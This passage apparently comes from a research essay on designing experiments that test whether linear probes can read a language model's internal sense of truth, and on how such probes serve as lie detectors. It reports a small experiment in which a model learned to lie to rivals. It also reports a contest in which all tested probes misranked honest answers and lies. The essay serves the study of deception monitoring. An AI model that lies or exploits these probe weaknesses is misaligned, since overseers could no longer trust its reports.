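Poulis and colleagues' harder statements were also longer, and the models may not have been able to solve them. A better test would use the same list for every question, such as Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund. Checking "The third city is in Germany" requires locating one city, while checking "Exactly two cities are in Germany" requires locating all five and counting. Researchers can word the statements to have the same number of tokens.

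Experimenters then need to remove the statements that the model can't judge. This matters a great deal in small models. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights supplied the right fact for only 64 of 200 prompts from a standard dataset. Because a guess is right half the time, one correct verdict isn't enough to show that the model can judge a statement. Six correct verdicts in a row would happen by chance once in 64 times if the guesses were independent. Guesses on different wordings of one question aren't fully independent, so some lucky guesses would remain.

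Researchers should train the probe only on single facts, then test it on each harder type of statement without retraining. A second probe, trained on that harder type, would show how much information about truth the hidden states contain. If the second probe succeeds and the first fails on statements the model judges correctly, the signal learned from single facts is not general.

If researchers keep only correct verdicts, however, a statement's truth always matches the verdict the model is about to give, so the two again can't be told apart. To separate them, researchers could instruct the model to give the wrong verdict on half of the statements, as von Klinski and colleagues did for their new probe. They could also read the hidden states before asking for a verdict.

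Jayabahu ran a small experiment of this kind. In one version of the game, the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe could read it by layer 4. When the model had to infer it, the probe stayed at chance until layer 16 and later reached 1.000, which suggests that the model was computing the answer. But a probe trained on stated bits scored as low as 0.28 on inferred ones, even though a new probe could read them perfectly.

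That fits the prediction that a signal for stated facts won't transfer to inferred ones, but the comparison is confounded because the model's behaviour changed along with the difficulty. It had learned to lie to every rival about stated bits, but lied in only 23.5% of cases when it had to infer the bit.

### How far results from small models extend

Nearly all of these experiments use open models, because researchers need to read and change hidden states. EleutherAI makes this point in its account of a July 2026 contest in which 19 teams built lie detectors for models with 27 to 120 billion weights. All five linear probes it tested ranked honest answers and lies in the wrong order on at least one dataset, so unreliable probes are not limited to very small models.

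Other findings may not carry over to frontier models, the most capable ones available. Marks and Tegmark's truth directions differed between models with 7 billion and 70 billion weights. Models also vary widely in their ability to combine facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Without writing out its reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%, better than the newer Opus 4.5.

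Training texts are unlikely to have linked many of these odd combinations, so memorisation is a poor explanation for the higher scores. Researchers relying only on Balesni and colleagues' tests with fully invented facts would have underestimated Gemini 3 Pro. Scaling up small models doesn't reliably predict its performance either. When Shi moved from a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to one with 14 billion, accuracy on two-step questions after ordinary training rose only from 30% to 38%.

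Frontier models also write out much of their working. Nwadike and colleagues argue that researchers should judge reasoning by whether the written steps are valid and actually produce the answer. For these models, a truth direction in one run may matter less than whether the model detects a false sentence in its own working. Testing this would mean editing the written working as well as the hidden states.

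Outsiders can run parts of these designs on closed models. They can ask a model whether matched statements are true and, where the company offers fine-tuning, teach it invented facts, as Balesni and colleagues did with GPT-4o. If a company doesn't reveal likelihoods, an open model's might serve as a rough substitute, since models tend to know the same things. On EleutherAI's trivia questions, when one model didn't know an answer, another also failed about 96% of the time, compared with about 23% overall. But likelihoods may differ more between models than knowledge does, and there is no substitute for the hidden states. Only the companies can remove a truth signal from their own models. Anthropic showed that such experiments are feasible on a commercial model when it replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal representation of Texas with that of California.
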